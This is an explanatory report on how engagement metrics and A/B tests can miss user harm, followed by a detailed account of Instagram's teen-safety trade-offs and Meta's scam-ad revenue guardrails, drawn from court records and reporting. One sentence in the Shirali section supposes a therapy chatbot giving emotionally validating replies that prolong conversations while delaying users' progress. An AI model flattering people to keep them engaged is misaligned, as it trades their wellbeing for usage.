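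In adversarial Goodhart, someone else with different aims exploits the metric. Once video-makers learn that a comment counts five times as much as a video watched to the end, some will post insults to provoke comments, much as the Polish party told Facebook it had done. Employees can also exploit a metric. Manheim and Garrabrant call one variety the cobra effect, after a supposed episode in colonial India in which British officials paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward.

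The categories help diagnose failures. A larger test would reduce the effect of luck on Tern's 200 results, for instance, but it would do nothing about video-makers who post insults. The categories don't show how common any of these failures is.

### Users who watch more than they want to

A platform could sincerely want to please its users and still get this wrong. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a platform that cares only about users' happiness but can observe only their behaviour. Each user has an impulsive self and a considered self, and the model treats the considered self's preferences as what the user really wants. After each clip there is a probability p that the impulsive self takes over and watches another without thinking. Otherwise the considered self decides. It wants another clip with probability q, and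 once it has had enough, further clips are worth nothing to it. Until then a clip is worth v on average, and every clip uses up time that would be worth W elsewhere. On average, then,

clips per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the clips the user wants, and the second covers the clips that follow once the user has had enough.

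For Maya, let v = 1.5 and W = 1, and let Tern's current feed have q = 0.9 and p = 0.5. One team improves the videos, which raises q to about 0.92. Another team makes the feed harder to put down, which raises p to 0.8.

| Feed | Clips she wants | Clips after that | Session length | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| Better videos | 13 | 1 | 14 | 5.5 |
| Harder to put down | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |

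Both teams can report that sessions grew from 11 clips to 14, but session length alone doesn't show which team helped her. If the second team keeps going, her sessions approach 15 clips while their value to her approaches zero. Beyond that point she stops opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey", and prove that when only p changes, the setting that maximises session length leaves users with no net benefit. The problem eventually shows up in retention, but only after a long run of apparently successful tests.

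A higher p isn't always bad, because clips that are harder to resist may also be more enjoyable. If they are, engagement and value rise together for a while before they diverge.

The model assumes that the mix of clips stays the same throughout a session, and that users can accurately estimate whether a visit will be worthwhile. The second assumption is generous, because it means that nobody in the model is worse off on average than if they had stayed away, whereas somebody who keeps misjudging visits could be. Kleinberg and colleagues also leave out how addictive substances change a person's physiology.

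Maya could try to retrain the feed by skipping the clips she regrets. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out how far ahead she would have to think. In this model users decide deliberately whether to start on a clip, but impulse determines how long they stay. Skipping a tempting clip costs something now, since even that clip has some value, and it pays off only once the feed has learned. If other users' tastes push the feed strongly enough towards tempting clips, skipping is worth it only for somebody who looks ahead by more than

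r(good) / (r(good) − r(tempting))

interactions, where r is the reward from each kind of clip. If a good clip is worth 10 and a tempting one 5, Maya has to look more than 2 interactions ahead. If the tempting one is worth 9, she has to look more than 10 ahead. Below the threshold she watches everything, and the feed goes on serving what holds her longest.

Users can steer the feed more easily if objecting takes little effort. Suppose that tempting clips keep Maya watching twice as long as good ones, and that pressing a "not interested" button reduces her reward by 0.5. The threshold then falls from 10 to 6. Shirali applies the same reasoning to chatbots. Emotionally validating replies from a therapy chatbot, for example, may prolong conversations while delaying progress. The model assumes that users know their own rewards and that the algorithm knows their strategies, so steering a real feed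 is probably harder.

### What an A/B test can detect

Even a company that counted harm directly could miss it, because serious harm is often rare. To detect a difference δ in a metric with standard deviation σ, a test needs roughly

n ≈ 16σ²/δ²

users in each group. The 16 comes from the usual conventions, which are an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none.

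Suppose Tern's users average 5 sessions a week, with a standard deviation of 6. A 0.5% rise is 0.025 sessions, so the test needs 16 × 36 / 0.025², or about 920,000 users per group. Tern could just about manage that, and a larger platform could do it easily.

Now suppose that 1 user in 100,000 ends up in hospital during the test after copying a stunt from a video, and that the new ranking raises this rate by 10%. For a rare yes-or-no event, σ² is roughly the rate, 0.00001, and δ is 10% of that, 0.000001. Detecting the increase would take about 160 million users per group, and Tern has 10 million users. In the sessions test, with 920,000 people in each group, Tern would expect about nine hospital cases in one group and ten in the other. Analysts could not distinguish that difference from chance, so they would correctly tell the launch reviewers that the test had found no significant increase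 in injuries.

Under this argument, companies have an excuse only for missing rare harms. If a harm affects 1 user in 100, a test can detect a 10% rise with about 160,000 users per group, far fewer than the sessions test needs. A large platform that overlooked an increase in unwanted messages to teenagers probably wasn't counting those messages. Meta, with 3.60 billion daily users, could even run the hospital test on less than a tenth of them, if it could find out who went to hospital.

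### Fifty small launches

Effects that are too small to detect can still add up. Suppose Tern launches fifty changes, each adding 0.5% to use and 1% to the rate of hospital cases. Together, they raise use by 28% (1.005⁵⁰ ≈ 1.28) and the rate of hospital cases by 64% (1.01⁵⁰ ≈ 1.64). Tern would need 16 billion people per group, about twice the world's population, to detect any one of the 1% increases. It would need about 5 million per group to compare people who received all fifty changes with people who received none, which would take every user it has.

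The example assumes that every launch pushes harm in the same direction. If half raised harm by 1% and half lowered it by 1%, the effects would almost cancel out. Harm therefore builds up only if changes that raise use also tend to raise harm. Facebook's experience with reshares suggests that some do. Other changes may raise use while reducing harm, as with YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos, which it says raised total watch time.

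### Harm outside the comparison

Some harm appears only after an A/B test has ended. An eating disorder, for instance, may take longer to develop than most tests last, and after a full launch there is no untreated group left to compare with. The feed also changes what people do, and their behaviour is then used to train the next version of the feed. Lerman regards this loop as one of the main sources of harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a user whose tastes shift with the recommendations, and found that the strong form of Goodhart's law can appear even in this very simple setting. A check against a fixed set of past data would miss this effect.

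A full launch can also change people's behaviour in ways a small test misses. When Tern tries a higher weight for comments on 1% of its users, video-makers have little reason to change what they post. Once everybody has the new formula, insults bring video-makers more views, so more of them post insults. The test may therefore measure the effect on that 1% accurately but predict the effect of the full launch poorly. Lerman describes MusicLab, an experiment in which people rated songs by unknown artists on a site that ranked them by earlier downloads. Otherwise identical copies of the site produced different hits, and a song's quality poorly predicted its popularity. Comparing users within one copy would not have shown the differences between copies.

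Some of the people harmed aren't users. If a prank video humiliates a passer-by who has no Tern account, the company records the views and comments as engagement, but the passer-by is in neither group.

Averages can also hide harm that falls on a few heavy users. Suppose Tern's users average sixty minutes a day, and a new autoplay setting adds an hour for 1% of them and nothing for anyone else. The average rises by 36 seconds, or about 1%, as it would if everybody had watched for another 36 seconds. Even if the extra hour went to people who were already watching for four hours a day, the reviewers would see an ordinary successful test.

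Theory can't determine how large the harm is in any real product. Nobody has measured Maya's p, and the 1% per launch in the hospital example is an assumption. At 0.1% per launch, fifty launches would raise the harm by 5%. If each launch instead reduced the harm by 0.1%, it would fall by about 5%. Only field experiments and records of actual injuries can show which figure is closest.

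## How did Instagram weigh teen safety against use?

For some of Instagram's safety settings, Meta's staff estimated both the harm and how much use the app would lose by preventing it. In 2020 the company's growth team forecast that making teenagers' accounts private by default would lose 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year. An internal slide listed the benefit as 5.4 million fewer unwanted interactions a day in direct messages. Instagram launched a partial version in 2021 and extended the default to all teenagers in late 2024.

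Both figures come from *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief in which six US school districts argued that their case against Meta and other platforms should go to trial. It quotes hundreds of internal documents and depositions (sworn pretrial interviews), but the districts' lawyers chose the quotations, and Meta disputes what they show. Trials in 2026 in Los Angeles, New Mexico, Tennessee and Oakland added live testimony. The New Mexico judge also made findings of fact, which carry more weight than anything in the brief. The Oakland judge approved a settlement with 29 states during the trial, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*, so the testimony there led to no findings.

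### Teenagers as a target

The Next Web's *'The young ones are the best ones'* reports that the states showed the Oakland court a 2016 email stating that Instagram's overall goal was "teen time spent". The school districts quote a weaker version from the deposition of Adam Mosseri, who has run Instagram since 2018. In that version, Zuckerberg was "suggesting" teen time spent as the top goal for 2017.

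Meta wanted teenage users because they tend to stay. An internal document estimated that someone who joined Facebook at 13 was worth about $350 over a lifetime, more than someone who joined later in their teens, and concluded that the company should acquire teenagers "as young as possible". By 2018 it was losing them, and a presentation put the present value of the loss at about $12 billion. Mosseri told the Los Angeles jury that Instagram makes less money from teenagers than from any other group, since they rarely click on advertisements and many have little to spend. The plaintiff's lawyer answered that people who join young tend to stay longer (Fortune, 2026). Both points can be true, because the $350 is a lifetime forecast and Mosseri was describing current income.

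Some of the early messages concerned phone use during school hours. *Order Denying Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, cites a 2015 message in which a Meta employee relayed feedback from teenagers and named "sneaking a look at your phone under your desk" as something to optimise for. The message ends with a smiley and may have been a joke, so it is weak evidence of a plan. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers cited it as background when she let one school district's case proceed, and she made no finding about it.

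In August 2026 Instagram's top data scientist told a Tennessee jury that the company now wants more teenage "sessions", not more time, though he admitted that time had been rising, according to Law360's *Instagram Wants Teen 'Sessions,' Not Time, Tenn. Jury Told*. Tessa Lyons, Instagram's vice-president of product, testified in the same trial that the algorithm is "not tuned to maximize time spent" but to give people value. She said advertising would be less lucrative if Instagram optimised for time, according to MLex (2026).

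A sessions target rewards bringing a teenager back rather than keeping one there, which makes notifications more valuable. Some staff doubted that it was any safer. The same federal court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes a document in which one employee wrote, "I worry that driving sessions incentivizes us to make our product more addictive." Another wrote that optimising for sessions "just naturally distributes more harm to teenagers". These are the opinions of individual employees, and the second became public through the districts' brief.

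### Private accounts by default

In August 2018 Guy Rosen, a senior Meta executive, emailed Mosseri that harassment starts when a stranger looks up a girl, messages her and gets talking. "That is where all the bad stuff happens", he wrote. The following year a Meta researcher interviewed Instagram users in Los Angeles, and almost all of them thought that young and new users should start with private accounts. The researcher recommended private accounts as the starting setting for every teenager, along with limits on tags, mentions and group messages from strangers. Someone on the growth team predicted that it would "likely smash engagement".

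Researchers revived the idea in March 2020 under the name "Smart Defaults", and the growth team forecast a loss of 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year. The researchers also described a milder option, inviting teenagers to opt in, which carried "less risk to engagement metrics". In April leadership ruled out any new default. According to an internal document in the districts' brief, leadership then asked the researchers for "a story that frames our decision that we've already made". They wrote a note defending the existing settings, arguing that limits would prevent new users from forming positive connections with people they didn't know. Such connections are a real benefit of open accounts, but leadership asked for the explanation after making the decision, so it is doubtful that they were the reason for it.

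Meta considered the question in a launch review that August. The policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams all recommended "Launch Now". Only the growth team recommended against launching, forecasting 2.2% fewer daily teenage users in five years. Meta did not launch, and staff later wrote that "the growth impact was too high" and that the company had scrapped the plan over growth concerns. The districts attribute the decision to "leadership" without naming anyone.

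At face value, the estimates imply that Instagram would have prevented about 1,300 unwanted interactions a year for every monthly user it lost (5.4 million × 365 ÷ 1.5 million). The ratio is rough, because the two figures may cover different groups of teenagers, and some unwanted messages may be spam rather than approaches by predators. The districts multiply the daily figure of 5.4 million by 365 to claim that a year's delay allowed 1.9 billion unwanted interactions "between adults and minors", although they first present the 5.4 million as unwanted interactions in general.

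In 2021 Instagram began showing new users under 16 a screen that asked whether they wanted a public or a private account, with "private" already selected. Instagram's former head of safety and well-being testified that Meta knew this would produce fewer private accounts than making them private automatically, and chose it because of growth concerns. One employee complained at the time that even this version had a "terrible impact" on teenage engagement and "no detectable benefit on integrity metrics". That message helps Meta as much as the districts, since it suggests that some staff doubted the safety gain, though the metrics may not have counted ordinary unwanted contact.

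Teenagers who already had accounts had to wait until 2024, when Instagram launched Teen Accounts, a package of default protections. *Instagram's Teen Safety Act* welcomed the change as "better late than never" and noted that it followed several years of state laws, lawsuits and a threatened act of Congress.

### Contact with adult strangers

Instagram's software can suggest a teenager to strangers even if the teenager's account is private. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) describes internal tests from June 2019 in which users who followed minors' accounts received recommendations for similar ones. It also reports that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who befriend children in order to abuse them, were teenagers. That figure would have to be compared with the share for ordinary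 adults to show how far the software was responding to the groomers' interests. But the judge found that Meta's features recommend vulnerable children to predators, and predators to children, when the software predicts engagement. Arturo Béjar, the former engineering director, told the court that the software is very good at matching people with their interests, and that it works just as well for an adult whose interest is young girls.

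According to the districts' brief, a 2022 audit found that the "Accounts You May Follow" feature had recommended 1.4 million potential violators to teenagers in one day. A 2023 document cited in the brief reported that the feature had recommended nearly 2 million minors to adult groomers in three months, and that 22% of those recommendations led to a follow request.

By about September 2020, staff had found 38 times as many inappropriate interactions with children in Instagram's direct messages as on Facebook Messenger. In March 2021 Meta announced that adults could no longer message teenagers who didn't follow them. Meta's *Beyond the Headlines* (2026) lists this restriction among the company's protections for teenagers. But in February 2022 an internal emergency revealed that half of the message requests to teenagers still came from adults. The block didn't cover adults whose age Meta's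 software couldn't predict or senders with no stated age. Meta acknowledged "many gaps in fulfilling our promise" in internal documents.

Under Teen Accounts, teenagers can receive messages only from people they follow or are already connected to. In its 2026 agreement with the states, Meta promised to keep restricting "potentially suspicious adults" from contacting teenagers.

The districts cite no forecast of how much use Instagram would have lost by fixing these recommendations. One witness testified that it was generally difficult to make any safety change that might significantly affect growth, which suggests a motive for the delay. Weak age detection and a staff shortage could also explain much of it. The record on this decision shows serious harm, but it doesn't show that launch reviewers weighed that harm against an estimate of lost use.

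### Hidden like counts

The best-measured trade-off concerned likes. Meta's research linked visible like counts to negative social comparison, in which people feel worse after comparing themselves with others. In 2019 Mosseri announced that Instagram would test hiding the counts in the United States, a plan called Project Daisy internally. Researchers concluded that hiding the counts made users "significantly less likely to feel worse about themselves", and that both teenagers and adults compared likes less. The change was described in one document as "one of the clearest things" Instagram could do for well-being.

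The tests also recorded a 1% fall in advertising revenue and a 0.29% fall in time spent. Zuckerberg reviewed the project in February 2020 and wrote that there was "something nice about not quantifying" likes, but that he was "unconvinced" a full launch would be positive. Another internal message called Daisy "pretty negative to FB metrics". Meta shelved it until 2021, then released it as an optional setting. At first 0.72% of users turned it on, and between January 2023 and March 2025, 3.48% of young users did.

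The reviewers had figures for the losses as percentages of revenue and time. The districts' brief describes the benefit only as a "statistically significant" improvement, which could be large or small. Staff complained that the bar for well-being gains was "too high to be achievable". A small average improvement for a billion people may be worth much more than 0.29% of their time, but there was no agreed way to compare the two.

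In the brief, the districts describe the whole growth team as "unrepentant" about Daisy based on one message, from someone who wrote that Instagram was "a social comparison app" and told colleagues to get used to it.

### Cosmetic-surgery filters

Some Instagram filters reshape a user's face in ways that would otherwise take plastic surgery, and Meta knew that teenage girls were among their heaviest users. In October 2019 the company temporarily banned the filters while it consulted 18 experts. A large majority recommended prohibiting them, citing known effects on body image and mental health.

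Nobody seems to have calculated how much a permanent ban would reduce growth. An internal list of key considerations included a predicted "negative growth impact", on the reasoning that any restriction reduces engagement if people go elsewhere. In May 2020 Zuckerberg lifted the ban. He let people create and share the filters but told staff not to promote them in Instagram's effects gallery.

A senior executive with two teenage daughters emailed him to object, writing that one of them had been in hospital twice, partly because of body dysmorphia (a preoccupation with imagined flaws in one's appearance). The executive wrote, "I respect your call on this and I'll support it", but wanted to record that it wasn't the right call given the risks. Of all these decisions, this one has the clearest record of who made it and what he was told. The compromise over the gallery may have reduced use of the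 filters somewhat, but the districts give no figures on this.

### Notifications at night

Meta's staff expected limits on notifications to reduce sessions and time spent, which Instagram used to measure its own performance. The New Mexico findings reproduce the logic of a slide from a May 2020 presentation, in which "Fewer Notifications" leads to "Fewer Sessions" and then to "Less Time Spent". The slide doesn't give the size of the effect or show that anybody rejected a safety setting because of it.

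Some of the affected use occurred when teenagers should have been asleep. According to an August 2022 presentation cited by the New Mexico court, 7.4% of weekly teenage users were on Instagram at times when it probably displaced sleep. The districts quote internal research in which 43.3% of weekly teenage users had at least one session between midnight and 4 a.m., and 4.6% had one every night. Among teenagers who spent at least 25 minutes on Instagram late every night, more than a third of that use came in sessions that began within five minutes of a notification. Some of those teenagers might have opened the app without the notification.

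Safety teams had proposed ways to silence notifications since 2017, under names such as "Off-Mode" and "Do Not Disturb". In interviews, teenagers unanimously said they would use one. Meta shelved several versions, then launched "Quiet Mode" in 2023, off by default. 0.26% of Instagram users turned it on. A former employee who worked on it testified that Meta made it less protective because of concern about growth and usage. The districts cite no estimate of how much a default Quiet Mode would have reduced use or how much sleep it would have saved.

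Teen Accounts also reversed this choice. When asked about Tennessee's claim that Instagram addicts teenagers by design, a Meta spokesperson said "the reverse is true" and pointed to Sleep Mode, which pauses notifications overnight by default (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre).

### Reminders to take a break

"Take a Break" prompts users to stop after about 20 minutes. Its team wanted to test a version that was on by default for new teenage users, but a company rule against "one-way doors" prevented the test. A one-way door was a feature that Meta could not switch off after launch, because doing so "looks really bad". The team also planned to disregard any version with "material ecosystem regressions", meaning significant losses in growth, engagement or revenue. Anna Stepanov's 2020 memo recorded much the same condition for changes to Facebook's ranking.

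Instagram released the reminder in 2021 as an opt-in. Forecasts showed that this version would have no effect on time spent or revenue, and that more than 99% of teenagers wouldn't use it. Actual adoption was 0.45%. Meta told the public that over 90% of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on, but that figure covers only the few who had opted in. SBS reports that Mosseri admitted in Oakland to promoting new teen safety tools without disclosing low adoption in early testing.

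The dispute over Take a Break continued after its launch. *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature* (Ortutay, 2026) reports testimony in Oakland from George Volichenko, a data scientist on Instagram's mental well-being team in 2022 and 2023. He said his team had argued for turning the feature on automatically for younger teenagers but had not got approval, because "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable." The Jerusalem Post reports that Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, confirmed that the company knew fewer people would use the feature if it wasn't on by default. Mosseri objected to the emphasis on one feature out of many. Take a Break has been on by default for teenagers since the launch of Teen Accounts.

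Because Meta refused to test the default, nobody knows how much it would have reduced use in 2021 or whether it would have helped. The low adoption of the opt-in version doesn't settle whether the default would have helped, because most people leave settings unchanged even if they would like the alternative.

### How the feed ranked posts for teenagers

Each of these settings was a separate proposal that somebody could accept or refuse, whereas the ranking objective affected every session. The New Mexico judge's strongest findings were about that objective. The court found that Meta uses recommendation algorithms that maximise engagement for all users, including teenagers. It quoted a June 2023 internal presentation which acknowledged that "teens have worse integrity experiences than adults" and that "teen ranking is especially driven by engagement terms". The second statement appears to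 mean that predicted clicks, comments and similar reactions counted for more in teenagers' feeds than in adults', though the quotation doesn't show how much more.

On this evidence the New Mexico court found that Meta had built features to optimise engagement and that these features "were and are harmful to teenagers". It also found that Meta's platforms are valuable to many people and that other companies share responsibility. The court cites a 2024 survey in which 50% of US teenagers used Instagram daily, compared with 73% for YouTube and 57% for TikTok. Lyons's testimony in Tennessee two weeks later is hard to reconcile with the court's statement that Meta optimises for "engagement and time spent". The court's finding deserves more weight, though Lyons was describing how the algorithm works now and much of the court's evidence was older.

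Meta limited how much a ranking change could worsen safety. According to technical documents in the districts' brief, it allowed a decline of up to 0.24% for teenagers but only 0.1% for users in general. The limit for teenagers may be looser because a test includes fewer of them and so measures their outcomes less precisely. But Meta's own expert conceded that it was "intuitively plausible" that the rule protected teenagers less than it should. If fifty changes each used the full allowance, harm would rise by about 13% for teenagers (1.0024⁵⁰ ≈ 1.127) and 5% for users in general (1.001⁵⁰ ≈ 1.051).

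Such increases can accumulate, as they did on Reels, Instagram's short-video feed. Meta launched more than 100 changes to Reels in the first half of 2021, and by its own count 17 made safety worse. A witness testified that the company "did not test" whether the changes interacted, and later saw that together they had worsened safety.

### What teenagers told Meta

In 2021 Meta asked 13- to 15-year-olds on Instagram what had happened to them there in a single week. The Next Web gives the results that the states presented in Oakland:

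| Experience in the past week | Share of 13- to 15-year-olds |
|---|---|
| Saw bullying | 27% |
| Compared themselves negatively with others | 21% |
| Received unwanted sexual advances | 13% |
| Saw violent content | 12.8% |
| Saw content about self-harm | 8.4% |

The survey took place in July, after Meta announced its limits on messages from adults. According to the districts, most of the unwanted advances came from strangers. About one in five also reported unwanted nudity. Tech Digest reports that Meta spokesman Andy Stone replied that this figure came from users' own answers, not a review of posts. He is right about the method, and teenagers can misremember when something happened or count material that Instagram's rules allow. But a review of posts would miss an unwelcome message that broke no rule.

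Béjar had raised this problem with Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, in an email that became an exhibit in Oakland. The harm that young people described was far more common than the "prevalence" Meta published. An expert in New Mexico explained that Meta's published reports measure how well the company detects problems, not how often users encounter them. If launch reviewers had relied on the published measure, they would have thought the product much safer than teenagers described.

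In Oakland, the states also emphasised another survey's finding that one teenager in five felt worse after using Meta's apps, while the company pointed to the 41% in the same survey who felt positively. Both figures belong in a fair account of Instagram, but the 41% is not evidence against the complaint about defaults, since people who enjoy the app could also have benefited from fewer messages from strangers.

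### Meta's defence, and the strength of the record

Meta admits part of the case. In his deposition, Zuckerberg agreed that problematic use is "a real issue for a meaningful portion" of users. According to MLex (2026), Lyons told the Tennessee jury that Meta knew some teenagers used Instagram more than they wanted to, and that it responded with time-management tools and parental controls. Meta's lawyer in Oakland said these tools dated back to 2018. Mosseri testified there that "there are no silver bullets to problems like this" and that "we have to do many things that add up," Michigan Public (2026) reports.

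The tools listed are real, but some did little. In March 2020 staff discovered that a feature telling users how long they had spent on the apps was miscounting the time. The districts quote messages in which staff considered withdrawing the feature and worried that the company would lose credibility with mental-health groups, but Meta left it in place.

The evidence that use was the deciding factor varies from one decision to another:

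| Decision | Evidence of a cost in use | Evidence that the cost decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Private accounts | Growth-team forecasts | Launch-review recommendations and later staff messages |
| Recommendations to adults | None in the brief | The districts' inference |
| Like counts | Test results | Staff messages; Zuckerberg's own message gives no reason |
| Filters | A prediction without a figure | An internal list of considerations |
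| Notifications | A slide in the New Mexico findings | A former employee's deposition |
| Break reminders | Meta did not test the default | Volichenko's testimony at trial, and an internal plan |

Apart from the notifications slide and Volichenko's testimony, this evidence reached the public mainly through the districts' brief. Meta could rebut the claims about private accounts, for instance, by releasing the full August 2020 review. The case for a trade-off is strongest for private accounts and break reminders, where documents and sworn testimony both support it. It is weakest for recommendations to adults, although the harm there was probably the most serious.

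Mosseri denied that there was a trade-off. "It's really hard to imagine any instance where prioritizing safety isn't good for revenue," he testified in Los Angeles, Newsday reports. An internal Instagram presentation from 2023, which the federal court quotes, gives him some support. It showed that teenagers who reported that social media interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete the app, so helping them might have kept them as users. In 2020, however, his company's growth team predicted the opposite for private accounts, and leadership acted on the prediction.

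Meta can now check that forecast by comparing teenagers' use before and after it introduced Teen Accounts. The districts could not make this comparison because their deadline for obtaining evidence passed before they could investigate what Meta knew about how well Teen Accounts worked.

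## Where else has safety been weighed against revenue or time spent?

According to an internal document, in the first half of 2025 Meta barred its team for vetting suspicious advertisers from taking any action that would cost the company more than 0.15% of total revenue, or about $135 million. Meta says the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

The dispute resembles the one over Instagram's teen settings, except that the harm here was fraud. Similar choices have come to light at TikTok, over a time limit for teenagers, and at Wells Fargo, a US bank whose staff opened accounts customers had not asked for.

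### How much Meta earned from scams

Most of what outsiders know about Meta's scam advertising comes from internal documents that Reuters described in a series of articles from November 2025. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the articles. Reuters quotes short passages, so readers depend on the reporters' selection. Andy Stone, Meta's spokesman, called it a "selective view" but did not claim the documents were fake.

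In late 2024 Meta's staff projected that 10.1% of that year's revenue, about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Stone called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but he declined to give a better one. The Media Leader's *Meta admits revenue from fraud and scam ads* (2026) reports that Rima Amin, a security policy manager at Meta, estimated at a London conference in early 2026 that "real scams" might have made up 3–4% of 2024 revenue. That would be $4.9 billion to $6.6 billion of Meta's $164.5 billion total.

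The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Another internal document put annual revenue from "higher risk" scam advertisements, those with clear signs of fraud, at about $7 billion, or 4.3% of revenue. The $16 billion figure overstates revenue from scams alone because it also covers illegal casinos, banned medical products and the like. But Amin's lower figure still amounts to billions of dollars a year. Meta's safety staff estimated in May 2025 that its platforms were involved in a third of all successful scams in the United States.

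### A guardrail around revenue

The manager overseeing the vetting team wrote, "Let's be cautious", and reminded colleagues, "We have specific revenue guardrails." The allowance had to cover honest advertisements blocked by mistake as well as fraudulent ones.

This guardrail metric protected revenue from safety work, just as the condition in Anna Stepanov's 2020 memo on Facebook's ranking protected engagement.

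Such a guardrail is especially awkward when the harm itself brings in money. When Instagram makes a teenager's account private, any lost use is a side effect, and a better design might avoid it. A scammer pays Meta directly, so Meta loses money by removing the advertisement even if the team makes no mistakes. (It doesn't lose the whole payment, because another bidder takes the space, usually for less.)

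By Amin's estimate, scams would have brought in $2.7 billion to $3.6 billion of the $90 billion Meta earned in those six months. The $135 million allowance is 4–5% of that scam revenue. The team could have removed somewhat more fraud than this because other advertisers would have bought some of the freed ad space, but it could hardly have removed most of the fraud while keeping to the limit.

However, Meta's other plans give Stone's account some support. After a meeting with Mark Zuckerberg in October 2024, executives aimed to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025, then to 6% in 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. The first cut alone is 2.8% of revenue, almost 19 times the allowance. Either other bidders would replace most of the lost revenue, or the allowance did not cover everything Meta planned to do.

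### How certain Meta had to be

Meta banned an advertiser only if its software estimated at least a 95% probability that the advertiser was committing fraud. If the estimates were accurate, 94 of every 100 advertisers scored at 94% were fraudsters, and Meta banned none of them. A wrongful ban can ruin a small business, but one fraudster can rob many people. A 95% threshold makes sense if wrongly banning one honest advertiser is as bad as leaving 19 fraudsters in place (0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19).

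Meta charged suspected fraudsters below the threshold more to win an advertising auction. With these "penalty bids", it sold fewer scam advertisements but earned more from each one. Stone said that the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue. If that is right, Meta gave up some revenue for safety. The method's weakness is that the most profitable frauds can best afford the surcharge.

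Meta also gave big spenders more chances. It blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for financial fraud, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes and stay active.

### Fines, and a law that cost more

A November 2024 document compared this income with the likely penalties. Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam advertisements that carried "higher legal risk", such as those impersonating a public figure or brand. The document concluded that this almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads." Another document anticipated fines of up to $1 billion, which Meta would have earned back in less than two months. The November document also recorded that leadership had decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Stone denied that this was company policy.

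Checking the identity of every advertiser would have made fraud harder. Staff estimated that this would cost about $2 billion to set up and could reduce revenue by up to 4.8%, or $7.9 billion on 2024 figures. They believed Meta could introduce it in any country within six weeks. Meta considered announcing such a plan in 2025, then cancelled the announcement. Stone said that verification was "not a silver bullet" and worked best alongside other measures.

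Regulators in Taiwan threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed all its profits there, and the company rushed to verify advertisers before the deadline.

Meta found in tests that scam advertisements fell immediately by as much as 29% in places that required verification. Taiwan's digital ministry reports a 96% fall in advertisements for investment scams, but it had also built its own scanning system and a portal for public complaints, so the fall can't be attributed to verification alone. Meta's software also showed the blocked advertisements more often to people in other countries, which recovered much of the lost revenue, and staff noted that the harm would move there too. A study of Taiwan alone would therefore overstate how much fraud the rule prevented.

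### The Chinese crackdown

Meta had already shown in China that it could reduce prohibited advertising quickly. Chinese companies can't reach domestic customers through Facebook, but they buy advertisements aimed at foreigners, which brought Meta more than $18 billion in 2024. Staff calculated that about 19% of this came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. A dedicated team cut the share to 9% in the second half of 2024.

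Then managers asked the team to pause. A document from late 2024 attributes the request to an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck". Meta disbanded the team and began admitting new Chinese advertising agencies again, and by mid-2025 the banned share was back to about 16%. Stone replied that the team was always temporary, and that Zuckerberg had told staff to "redouble efforts" against such harms everywhere, including China. Reuters could not establish what Zuckerberg had asked for, so the document is weak evidence that he wanted less enforcement. The figures are better evidence that Meta stopped using a method that had worked.

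In a smaller case, decided in May 2025, Meta staff found that 800 Chinese accounts had generated $28 million in prohibited advertising in a month. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies that controlled most of the money, a colleague wrote that it would not, because "the revenue impact is too high." The enforcement team proposed closing accounts responsible for only $2.8 million a month, and wanted to check first that colleagues responsible for advertising growth wouldn't object. Stone said the numbers were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

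### What followed in 2026

Meta has since moved most of the way towards the advertiser verification it had put off. In March 2026 it announced that verified advertisers would bring in 90% of its advertising revenue by the end of the year, up from 70% (Meta, 2026). It said the other 10% would come from low-risk businesses such as a local ice-cream shop. It also reported removing more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone complained, but these figures don't show how much fraud remained.

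Governments have sued Meta over the same documents. In a May lawsuit, Santa Clara County alleged that Meta used "guardrails" to block anti-scam work that cost too much (Insurance Journal, *California County Suing Meta Over Scam Ads*, 2026). In October Rhode Island became the first US state to bring such a case. The state also alleges that Meta's tools help advertisers reach the people most likely to respond to fraud (Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*). Meta called the suit "unfounded" and accused the attorney general of refusing to discuss its protections (Horwitz and Paul, *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*, 2026).

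Meta won one of these disputes when a federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action over investment scams on Facebook, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams*. He ruled that federal securities law barred the plaintiffs' state claims, which does not settle whether Meta tolerated fraud.

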